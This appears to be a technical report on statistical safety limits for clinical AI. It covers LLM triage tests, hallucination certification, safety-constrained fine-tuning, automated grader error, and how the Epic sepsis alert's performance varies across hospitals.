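In 2024, *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* reported a test in which ChatGPT twice sorted the same 150 invented messages from kidney patients by urgency. It got 140 (93%) right each time. But its mistakes on the 50 emergency messages fell from four to one, and its mistakes on the 50 non-urgent messages rose from one to four, so at least six messages must have changed between right and wrong.

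Answers also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, also from 2024, combined nine prompts with 391 simulated patients and ran each combination ten times, producing 35,190 results. This design separates variation between repeats of the same prompt from variation between different prompts. Patients with the same problem will rarely type the same message, and a low failure rate for one wording may not hold for another.

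A model must answer a question acceptably 299 times, without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate on that question is below 1%. For 1,000 questions, that is 299,000 answers, far more than experts can read. In practice, limits on the failure rates of individual questions therefore depend on automated grading.

### Certifying one question at a time

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, limits the probability of a hallucination, a fluent but false statement, for one fixed question. R is 1 if an answer is false and 0 if it is not, and ε is the largest acceptable share of false answers. The method tests the question before it answers the user:

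1. Generate an answer, and have an automatic verifier mark it as true or false.
2. Calculate p̂, the share of false answers among the n generated so far, and the margin m = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ).
3. If p̂ + m ≤ ε, certify the question and give the user the next answer.
4. If p̂ − m > ε, reject the question and give no answer.
5. Otherwise, generate another answer. If the question is still undecided at a maximum number of answers, give no answer.

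The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which the Seldonian insulin algorithms can also use. The log₂(2n) term widens the margin because a bad question is more likely to pass by luck when it is checked after every answer.

The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and general-knowledge questions rather than medical ones. The hard group included questions that nobody can answer yet, such as questions about future events. The tolerance ε was 40%, δ was 5%, and the maximum was 40 answers.

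| Questions | Certified | Rejected | Average answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

According to the verifier, none of the answers given to users was false. Two simpler methods, which rely on the model's confidence or on agreement between repeated answers, accepted nearly all questions and made many errors on the hard ones.

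However, the reported averages of 9.3 answers for certification and 6.1 for rejection are too low to fit the printed formula. With these settings, certification takes at least 17 answers even if all are true, and rejection takes at least 7 even if all are false. The experiments seem to have used a different rule from the one in the theorem, so they don't test the stated guarantee.

A tolerance of 40% is also far too high for medical advice, and at lower tolerances the method needs more answers than a chatbot could generate while a patient waits. By the same formula, certifying a question takes about 1,220 true answers at a tolerance of 5% and about 32,300 at 1%, where an exact test of a fixed size needs 299.

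The user also receives a new answer that the verifier has not checked. If the verifier is reliable enough to certify the question, the system could return an answer that has already passed its check.

The paper argues that calibrated confidence cannot replace this test. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. A model that is wrong 10% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence is therefore calibrated, but no confidence cut-off can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Any rule that accepts answers by their confidence will have a 10% error rate among them, so it cannot meet a limit below 10%.

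The example proves less than the paper claims, because a cut-off of 95% would reject every answer and so meet a 5% limit. A better reason for doubt is that calibration is usually measured as an average over questions. If a model is always right on one question and right 80% of the time on another, a confidence of 90% on both is calibrated overall, but the error rate on the second question is 20%, twice the 10% that the confidence implies.

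When errors differ in severity, the paper gives each answer a severity score C and requires P(C > τ) ≤ ε. Medical use would need this version because a wrong dose is more serious than a wrong date.

### Fine-tuning with a limit on lost safety

A developer can also apply a chance constraint while training the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, and it can weaken safe behaviour even when the new data are harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how often this happens. They start with a set of prompts that each have a known safe answer, and define

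R = log(probability of the safe answer before fine-tuning) − log(its probability afterwards).

With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 (α in the paper), the probability of the safe answer may fall by more than about 9.5% on at most 5% of the prompts.

Training can't work directly with a count of violations. It changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps that follow a slope, but the count is flat until a prompt crosses τ, and then it jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that is never below it:

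ramp = max( 1 + β(R − τ), 0 ), with β = 10.

If the ramp averages at most 5%, no more than 5% of prompts can have a risk above τ. There is also an exponential version, exp(β(R − τ)), which is smooth everywhere. The table uses β = 10 and τ = 0.1 for both.

| R | Violation count | Ramp | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
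| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 55 |

At these settings the ramp simplifies to 10R for any positive R. The constraint then requires the losses to average at most 0.005, with every gain counted as zero so that gains on some prompts cannot offset losses on others. Despite the paper's title, this is a strict limit on an average. It also keeps conditional value at risk at or below 0.1, because setting c = 0 in the formula for that measure gives 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. But the correction gives every prompt with a loss the same weight, whether R is 0.01 or 1. The exponential gives large losses more weight, but with β = 10 an unchanged model would score 0.37 and fail the 5% limit before training began.

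The constraint requires g, the average of the ramp minus ε, to be zero or less. At each training step, the algorithm first finds the change to the weights that would most improve performance on the task. If that change would raise g too fast, the algorithm adjusts it by the smallest amount that prevents this. Suppose the model is exactly at the limit, the proposed change is 3 for one weight and 1 for another, and g rises only with the second weight. The corrected change is 3 for the first weight and 0 for the second.

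If g is already above zero, the step also has to lower it. In the experiments, each step had to remove the whole predicted excess. Because the algorithm estimates g from only ten safety prompts at a time, a step can still break the limit, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer.

The safety data come from BeaverTails, a public collection of general, non-clinical prompts and answers labelled as safe or unsafe. The researchers first trained three models on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, for each of three tasks, which were judging sentiment, sorting news and solving school mathematics problems. They used an automated classifier to judge the models' responses to 700 harmful prompts. The table gives the share of harmful responses, followed by the accuracy on mathematics.

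| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0%, 17.0% | 63.7%, 63.3% | 36.0%, 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6%, 25.0% | 68.1%, 30.0% | 54.8%, 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6%, 17.5% | 89.4%, 35.5% | 79.4%, 26.8% |

The constraint kept harmful responses close to their starting level, but the smallest model lost most of its improvement in mathematics. The same model lost little on sentiment, where its accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

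The original Llama model gave harmful responses to 55.3% of the prompts. The first stage of training was supposed to make it safer but raised this to 78.6%, and the resulting model became the reference. A limit on change from that reference preserves an unsafe starting point, as with the insulin algorithm that compared new settings with old ones.

The tolerance ε also had little effect. In a test on the smallest Qwen model, the harmful share stayed between 30% and 32% as ε rose from 1% to 20%, with no consistent trend. Entesari and Fazlyab do not report how many safety prompts had losses above 0.1, so their results support the method as a defence against harmful fine-tuning but do not show that it met its chance constraint.

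A clinical version would need safe answers that clinicians had written or approved. Even then, R would track the probability of only one text, and a model can become less likely to write that text while giving the same advice in other words.

### Clinical tests of urgent advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, in January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its advice on how urgently to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and three physicians set the right level of urgency. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family made a misleading remark, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

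In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. These responses covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a further test of four classic emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists how many responses to each vignette recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

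| Emergency | With objective findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection (tear in the main artery) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Across all six conditions, 17% of the service's responses were under-triaged. Most of those failures were in asthma cases, where the rate was 88%. Let R be the under-triage rate for one condition and τ the threshold. R exceeds τ for one of the six conditions when τ = 50%, and for two when τ = 10%. If the six were a random sample of emergencies, the first result would be consistent with R exceeding 50% in up to 58% of emergencies. But the researchers chose the conditions deliberately, so neither 52% nor 17% estimates the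 rate for emergencies in general.

Each variant was run only once, so the effects of the changed details can't be separated from the model's randomness. Sixteen responses per vignette is also a small sample, since even zero errors would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%.

Some failures were almost perfectly consistent. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results. The banner never appeared for ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

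A service could meet a limit on under-triage alone by sending everyone to hospital. ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessarily urgent care in 83 of 128 responses (65%) to non-urgent cases, although it sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

Newer models have done better on some questions, but there is still too little evidence to support a low tolerance. A 2026 blinded comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, evaluated three models on questions about breathing problems. The bounds in the last column assume that the responses are independent.

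| Model | Under-triage, all 150 responses | Under-triage, 50 high-risk responses | Major safety errors, 50 high-risk responses | 95% upper bound on major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 22% | 34% |

Each model's under-triage rate was much lower over all responses than over high-risk ones. A developer who reported only the overall rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could claim a rate below 5%, although it was 8% for the patients most likely to come to harm.

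### Errors by automated graders

When harm is rare, an automated grader can flag more safe answers than harmful ones. Suppose 0.5% of answers are harmful, and the grader flags 80% of those and 2% of the safe ones. In 10,000 answers, it flags 40 of the 50 harmful ones and 199 of the 9,950 safe ones. The reported rate of harm is about 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and only about one in six flagged answers is harmful.

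The grader's known error rates can correct this figure. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, q the share the grader flags, s the share of harmful answers it catches and f the share of safe answers it flags. Then q = sp + f(1 − p), which rearranges to

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Here p = (0.0239 − 0.02)/(0.8 − 0.02) = 0.005, the true rate.

The result is very sensitive to f, which must be estimated from answers that experts have labelled. If the grader flags 20 of 1,000 safe answers, the 95% interval for f runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The corrected rate is 1.5% at the lower end and negative at the upper end, so the data are consistent with no harm. Having the grader read more answers barely helps, because the uncertainty about f remains.

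With 10,000 graded answers, lowering the upper bound on p to 1% would take about 6,000 expert-labelled safe answers, even if s were known exactly. Experts could instead read 773 randomly chosen answers and show that p is below 1% if at most three are harmful. At a true rate of 0.5%, each plan would succeed about half the time, but the second would need far fewer expert labels.

The grader is more useful for choosing which answers experts read. Experts could check all 239 flagged answers, where they would find 40 harmful ones, and a random 1,000 of the other 9,761. If none of the 1,000 is harmful, then by the rule of three at most about 29 of the unflagged answers are harmful. Adding the 40 flagged ones gives an upper bound of about 0.7% of all 10,000 answers. If one of the 1,000 is harmful, the bound is about 0.9%.

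Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, allow a system to give an answer only if the estimated probability that the answer is harmful is below a chosen limit. They measure how often a classifier is right on labelled examples, then use Bayes' theorem to convert its output into that probability. With the grader above, an unflagged answer has about a 0.1% probability of being harmful and would pass a 1% limit. But the user has to supply the overall rate of harm in advance. If that rate were 5% instead of 0.5%, an unflagged answer would have just over a 1% probability of being harmful and would fail.

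As with the X-ray labels, a mistake goes undetected if the model and the grader share it. If both have learned the same wrong dose for a drug, a method that certifies one question at a time could certify a question even though the model always gives a dangerous answer to it.

### Test questions and real patients

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters for the level of urgency, and answer even if it would normally ask for more details. Patients rarely write such instructions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that this format caused many of the failures. They could not use ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested five general models. In one experiment, each model answered the same asthma case 50 times. It had to choose a letter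 in 25 of them and could answer in its own words in the other 25. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's observed failure rate on one clinical case fell from 100% to zero when only the answer format changed. With only 25 answers, the upper bound on the true failure rate in the new format is still 11%.

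The results do not support blaming the format alone. On 16 of the original asthma prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time and Claude Opus 4.6 only seven times, the reverse of their ranking in the forced-choice experiment. Removing the original instructions step by step improved some models and made others worse. In a broader test of 17 scenarios, patient-style messages without instructions raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%, so about 30% of answers were still wrong.

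That broader test also relied on two of the tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to grade the free-text answers. They agreed on 94.7% of answers, but both could be wrong where they agreed. They disagreed on 5.3%, almost as much as the 6.4-point improvement.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that results would be no better with real patients than with the vignettes, because people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients can also answer follow-up questions, which might prevent errors, so results with patients could be better or worse. Their objection is reasonable, but neither study included patients. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, considers real-world triage the decisive test and thinks human clinicians still do better at it.

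A requirement for real use would probably apply to whole conversations. If a conversation contained ten answers, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 10%. Testers would also have to find out which patients really had emergencies, including by following up those the service had told to stay at home, since it may have wrongly reassured some of them. If one conversation in 100 involved an emergency, collecting 299 emergencies would take about 30,000 conversations.

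## Sepsis alerts in hospitals where they were not developed

Hundreds of American hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The software leaves treatment to doctors, unlike the learned sepsis policies. Researchers have compared its warnings with later diagnoses at enough hospitals to show how much its performance varies between them.

The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used electronic health record system. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

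Epic released the first version of its sepsis alert software in 2018 and reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 independent results and found an average of 0.65. In one of the studies, at the University of Michigan, the software missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

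Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. The tool's first version also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could send an alert after a doctor had suspected an infection.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The second version did better than the first at every site, with areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, but more than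 100 organisations still used the first version.

Two other studies ran the second version without showing its scores to staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without retraining at three Boston-area hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrained copy at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The shares of visits flagged are calculated from the published error rates.

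| Hospitals | Version | Alert threshold | Sepsis cases missed | Visits flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | First | 6 | 67% | 18% | 12% |
| Michigan | Second, retrained | 14 | 40% | 19% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Second, retrained | 29 | 40% | 15% | 26% |
| Emory | Second, retrained | 37 | 40% | 8% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | Second, retrained | 35 | 40% | 5% | 20% |
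| Tufts Medicine | Second, general | 25 | 38% | 14% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham | Second, retrained | 9 | 18% | 21% | 11% |

All four sites have the same figure of 40% because Wong and colleagues set each threshold afterwards so that the software would catch 60% of cases. The matching figures therefore don't show that the software worked equally well at those sites. If all four had used a threshold of 25, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases and the other three would have missed less than 40%. A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold and expect the same result.

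The 40% missed-case rate also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the software's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would raise the rate to 58% at Michigan and 46% at Emory. That may be too harsh, since doctors had usually begun to act on these cases already, but anyone setting a safety requirement has to specify which cases to include.

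It also has to define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three standard definitions and found areas under the curve of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That spread is almost as large as the spread across the four health systems.

### A constraint over hospitals

Let R be the share of a hospital's sepsis cases for which the software gives no alert before the sepsis begins. A site-level constraint requires

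P(R > τ) ≤ ε,

where the probability is over hospitals that might install the software. With τ = 50% and ε = 5%, at most one hospital in twenty may miss more than half of its cases.

A hospital could catch every case of sepsis by flagging every patient, so the requirement must also limit the number of alerts. False alerts are already a heavy burden. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

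Many hospitals reduce this burden by muting a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area calculated over individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts led to the muting of later ones that mattered. Testing the software without the mute would therefore not establish R for a hospital that mutes alerts.

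### The average hospital and the next one

Results from several hospitals differ for two reasons. The software may really work better at some than at others, and each hospital has observed only a limited number of patients. A random-effects model separates the two:

result at hospital i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ.

Here μ is the average over all hospitals, uᵢ is the difference between hospital i's true performance and that average, and eᵢ is the sampling error. The standard deviation of the uᵢ, written B, measures how much true performance varies between hospitals. (Statisticians usually call it τ, but here τ is the threshold.) Observing more patients reduces eᵢ but does not change uᵢ.

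For the first version of the Epic model, Patel and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences. That percentage, called I², is close to 100% whenever the studies are very large, even if the differences are small. A hospital can therefore use B, but not I², to judge how far its own result might be from the average.

The areas at the 11 sites were 0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72. Their mean is 0.648 and their standard deviation is 0.063. Since the sampling errors are tiny, 0.063 is also a good estimate of B. With k sites of equal weight, the two intervals are

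confidence interval for the average hospital = mean ± t × B/√k

prediction interval for the next hospital = mean ± t × B√(1 + 1/k).

The multiplier t accounts for the uncertainty in B, which is estimated from only a few sites. For 95% intervals, t is 2.23 with 11 sites and 3.18 with four.

The same calculation works for missed cases, but not with the 40% figures, because the researchers fixed them. Wong and colleagues also report the share of scores from the four hours before sepsis that were below the alert threshold: 75% at Michigan, 58% at Oregon, 56% at Emory and 63% at MetroHealth. These figures illustrate the calculation, but they don't give the share of patients missed, because a patient with one low score may still have had an alert from another.

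| Measure | Sites | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for the next hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, first version | 11 | 0.65 | 0.063 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
| Scores below the threshold, second version | 4 | 63% | 8.5 points | 49% to 77% | 33% to 93% |

The confidence interval for the first version suggests the software is mediocre. The prediction interval means the next hospital could find it anywhere from useless to about as good as Epic reported. If researchers found the same mean and spread in 100 hospitals, the confidence interval would narrow to about 0.64 to 0.66, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.52 to 0.77.

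Even these prediction intervals are probably too narrow. Nine of the 11 results came from a single hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan, so they resemble each other more than results from 11 unrelated hospitals would.

A site-level constraint applies to the next hospital, so we use the prediction interval to check it. Suppose the probability that a hospital's share of low scores exceeds 80% (τ) must be at most 5% (ε). If we treat the estimates from the four health systems as exact and assume a normal distribution, about 2% of hospitals exceed 80%, and the software passes. Allowing for the uncertainty in a mean and spread estimated from four sites raises the probability for the next hospital to about 9%, which is over the limit.

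The 9% is still an average over the sets of four sites that researchers might have studied, like the average guarantee in conformal risk control. With only four sites, a regulator who wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of hospitals are below a limit has to set that limit 5.14 standard deviations above the mean. That comes to 107%, so the regulator can't use these data to certify any limit below 100%.

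### Thousands of patients in a few hospitals

Suppose a company tests its software in five randomly chosen hospitals with 10,000 sepsis cases each. It will know each hospital's missed-case rate to within about one percentage point. But there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five is among the worst 5% of hospitals, in which case the company has no direct data on the hospitals the constraint is about. If none of the five has a missed-case rate above τ, the 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals that do is 45%. Testing ten times as many patients at the same five hospitals would not lower that bound.

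The company could get a lower figure by assuming that results across hospitals follow a normal distribution, as in the calculation above. But five results can't show whether that assumption holds for the worst 5% of hospitals. A few hospitals with an unusual laboratory system could do far worse than the results at most hospitals suggest.

The hospitals in validation studies are also not a random sample. They usually have researchers with the time and data to do the studies, and they may be better than other hospitals at installing the software.

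Some of the variation has identifiable causes. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. At Tufts Medicine, the second version missed 65% of cases in patients under 34 and 33% in those over 69, so it will probably miss a larger share of cases in a hospital with many young patients. A model that includes such factors can predict better for a particular hospital, but four or five hospitals are too few to estimate the effects of several factors.

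Performance doesn't always differ much between hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, in emergency departments at four sites in another health system. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.91 and 0.96 at every site. But the sites all belonged to one organisation, and emergency departments may be an easier setting. Dutta and colleagues found an area of 0.90 for predictions made in emergency departments, compared with 0.76 in intensive care.

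### Noise that looks like a bad hospital

When hospitals observe few patients, some will appear to break a limit by chance. Suppose every hospital has a true error rate of 2% and observes 200 patients. The expected number of errors per hospital is four, but about 11% of hospitals will record seven or more, a rate above 3%. With τ = 3% and ε = 5%, the software would seem to fail, although no hospital's true rate is above the limit. If each hospital observed 2,000 patients, only about 0.1% would record an error rate above 3%.

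The precision of a missed-case rate depends on the number of sepsis cases, which is much smaller than the number of patients. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study, both critical access hospitals, together had 11,215 visits but only 102 sepsis cases. If each had 51 cases and a true missed-case rate of 18%, its recorded rate could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 28%.

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which moves each hospital's result towards the average:

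estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × average, with w = B²/(B² + S²).

S is the standard error of the hospital's own result. A hospital with few patients has a large S and a small w, so its estimate stays close to the average.

Suppose true error rates average 2% across hospitals, with a standard deviation (B) of 0.5 percentage points. With 200 patients, the standard error of a hospital's recorded rate (S) is about 1 point, so the weight given to that rate, w = B²/(B² + S²), is about 0.2. A hospital that records 3.5% therefore gets an estimate of 2.3%. The estimate is much closer to the average because most recorded rates this high are largely due to chance. Over many hospitals, the shrunken estimates are closer to the true rates than the recorded rates are.

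Suppose a hospital's true rate is 6% because someone connected a laboratory feed wrongly, and the hospital records 12 errors in 200 patients. That result is strong evidence of a problem, since a hospital with a true rate of 2% would record 12 or more errors less than once in 1,000 times. Yet the hospital passes a limit of 3%, because its shrunken estimate is only 2.8%. Shrinkage lowers the estimate this much because the model assumes that true rates follow a normal distribution with a small spread, which makes a rate of 6% practically impossible.

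Counting hospitals above the limit also gives the wrong answer with either kind of estimate. In this example, about 2.3% of hospitals have true rates above 3%.

| What the analyst counts | Share of hospitals above 3% |
|---|---|
| True rates | 2.3% |
| Recorded rates, 200 patients each | About 13% |
| Shrunken estimates | Less than 0.1% |

The recorded rates vary more than the true rates because they include noise, and the shrunken estimates vary less than the true rates. To estimate P(R > τ) over all hospitals, an analyst should use the distribution that the random-effects model fits to the true rates.

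A decision about one hospital is better based on the probability that its true rate exceeds τ, as in cancer dose-finding. Even under the overconfident model, the hospital that recorded 6% has about a one in three chance of a true rate above 3%, whereas a hospital that recorded 2% has about a 1% chance. Investigating any hospital with a probability above 5% would catch the wrong connection. The analyst should also check the raw results for any that fit the model very poorly.

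### Checks that accuracy measures miss

A model can score well on accuracy measures and still break a safety limit. Ahmed showed this in *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI* (2025, AAAI symposium), using models that predicted length of hospital stay rather than sepsis. Ahmed wrote the safety requirements as short programs that run alongside the model. They check that the incoming data has no gaps or wrong times, that each output is possible, that the number of alerts is within a set limit, and that the model keeps meeting its targets for calibration, interval coverage and fairness between groups.

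Ahmed ran the checks on data from one hospital (MIMIC-IV) and on a multi-hospital dataset in the style of eICU, a collection of intensive care records. The models predicted length of stay and gave a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. In the multi-hospital data, the average error was acceptable, but the ranges contained the true value much less often than the stated probability.

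These two results are compatible. Suppose every prediction is wrong by two days and every range extends 1.5 days on either side of the prediction. An average error of two days might be good enough for planning beds, but none of the ranges would contain the true value. A 90% coverage target is a chance constraint because it requires the true value to fall outside the range at most 10% of the time.

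Some models also gave well-calibrated probabilities but exceeded the limit on alerts. Suppose a model gives 300 of 1,000 patients a 25% risk of a long stay, and 75 of those 300 have one. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if the alert threshold is 20% and staff can handle 100 alerts, the model produces three times as many as they can handle.

Simple changes, such as widening the ranges or moving the alert threshold, often fixed the violations without making the predictions less accurate. But a wider range is less useful to a doctor and a higher threshold usually misses more cases, and the accuracy score does not include either effect. A site-level constraint would also require separate checks at each hospital, because coverage can be good over all the data but poor at one hospital.

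### P(harm) and monitoring after deployment

Validation studies measure whether the software's predictions are correct, but patients can be harmed when staff ignore a correct prediction or trust a wrong one. *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes tracking harm itself after a hospital installs an AI system. The term P(harm) adapts P(doom), shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The paper focuses on small errors that accumulate, for example when doctors gradually lose skills or come to rely too much on the software.

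They define P(harm) for one version of a model in one clinical workflow. It is the estimated probability that an independently reviewed patient encounter involving the AI has an adverse outcome of at least a stated severity within a stated time, adjusted for how ill the patients were and how the hospital works. In this report's notation, R is the severity of the outcome, τ is the stated severity and P(harm) is the exceedance probability. The definition has no tolerance ε, so a hospital would have to add one to turn the estimate into a requirement.

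The hospital must also choose the estimator in advance. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker suggest either a risk-adjusted rate of harm, with an interval around it, or a hierarchical model. A hierarchical model is a random-effects model of the kind described above, so it too can hide a bad site by shrinking its results towards the average.

P(harm) does not measure how much harm the AI caused unless the hospital also has a valid comparison, such as similar patients treated without the AI. For example, in Wong and colleagues' study of four health systems, about 7% of sepsis patients died in hospital at Michigan and about 13% at Oregon, although the software identified sepsis better at Oregon. The difference in death rates probably reflects differences between the patients more than the software's performance.

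Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker describe the evidence behind their proposal as early and mixed, and present each route to harm as something to monitor, not as proven. Both declare competing interests. Loaiza-Bonilla co-founded and holds equity in two companies, Massive Bio and AEQUIS AI, and is an inventor on four AI patents. Thaker is affiliated with the company Bayta Systems. They report no funding for the work. The definition can be judged on its merits, but a hospital should get independent advice before buying monitoring services based on it.

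A single fault can affect many hospitals at once if they share a supplier. A limit on the probability for a single hospital doesn't distinguish this from separate local faults. Suppose each of the 731 hospitals with the second Epic model has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault each year. If the faults are independent, about seven hospitals have one each year on average. If they all come from the same faulty update, all 731 hospitals have one in one year out of 100, and none do in the other 99. Both cases meet a 1% limit for each hospital, so a national regulator would also want a limit on the probability that many hospitals fail together.

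### Harm that nobody reports

A hospital can't review harm that it doesn't know about. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) explains that patients and families are often the first to notice a safety problem, but they usually can't see that AI played a part in their care. Staff may not know either, or may blame a colleague for an error that began with the software. Frequent updates can also change the risks without anyone noticing.

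Under-reporting makes an absence of harm reports much less informative. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without harm give an upper bound of about 1% on the harm rate. But if staff report only one in ten harmful events, 300 encounters without a report are consistent with a harm rate of up to about 10%.

The choice of encounters to review can also bias the estimate upwards. Suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters are harmful, and staff report 30 of those along with 170 harmless ones. A review of the 200 reports would find harm in 15%, although the true rate is 1%. The hospital needs to review a random sample to estimate the rate, but it can use reports to find individual problems.

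Sepsis data have another gap, because the definition Wong and colleagues used counts a patient only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the doctor misses the infection and the software raises no alert, the case doesn't appear in the data. Suppose doctors and the software both miss 10 of 100 true cases, and the software misses 36 of the other 90. The software's recorded miss rate is 40%, but its true miss rate is 46%.

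### Alerts that change the outcome they predict

Alerts that help prevent sepsis can make the software appear less accurate. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without any alerts, and the software flags 60 of them. Early treatment then prevents sepsis in 20 of the 60, so those 20 count as false alarms. The records show the other 80 cases, of which the software flagged 40, so its missed-case rate appears to have risen from 40% to 50%.

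An alert can also cause a false alarm to be counted as a correct prediction. It may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who is ill for another reason, and the patient then meets the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and that the hospitals already had alerts from the old one. This is some reassurance, but the rate would also stay the same if prevented cases and extra diagnoses cancelled out.

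The distortion gets worse if a developer retrains the software on these records, because the patients it helped look as if they were never in danger. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) identifies such feedback loops as an obstacle to updating Sepsis Watch.

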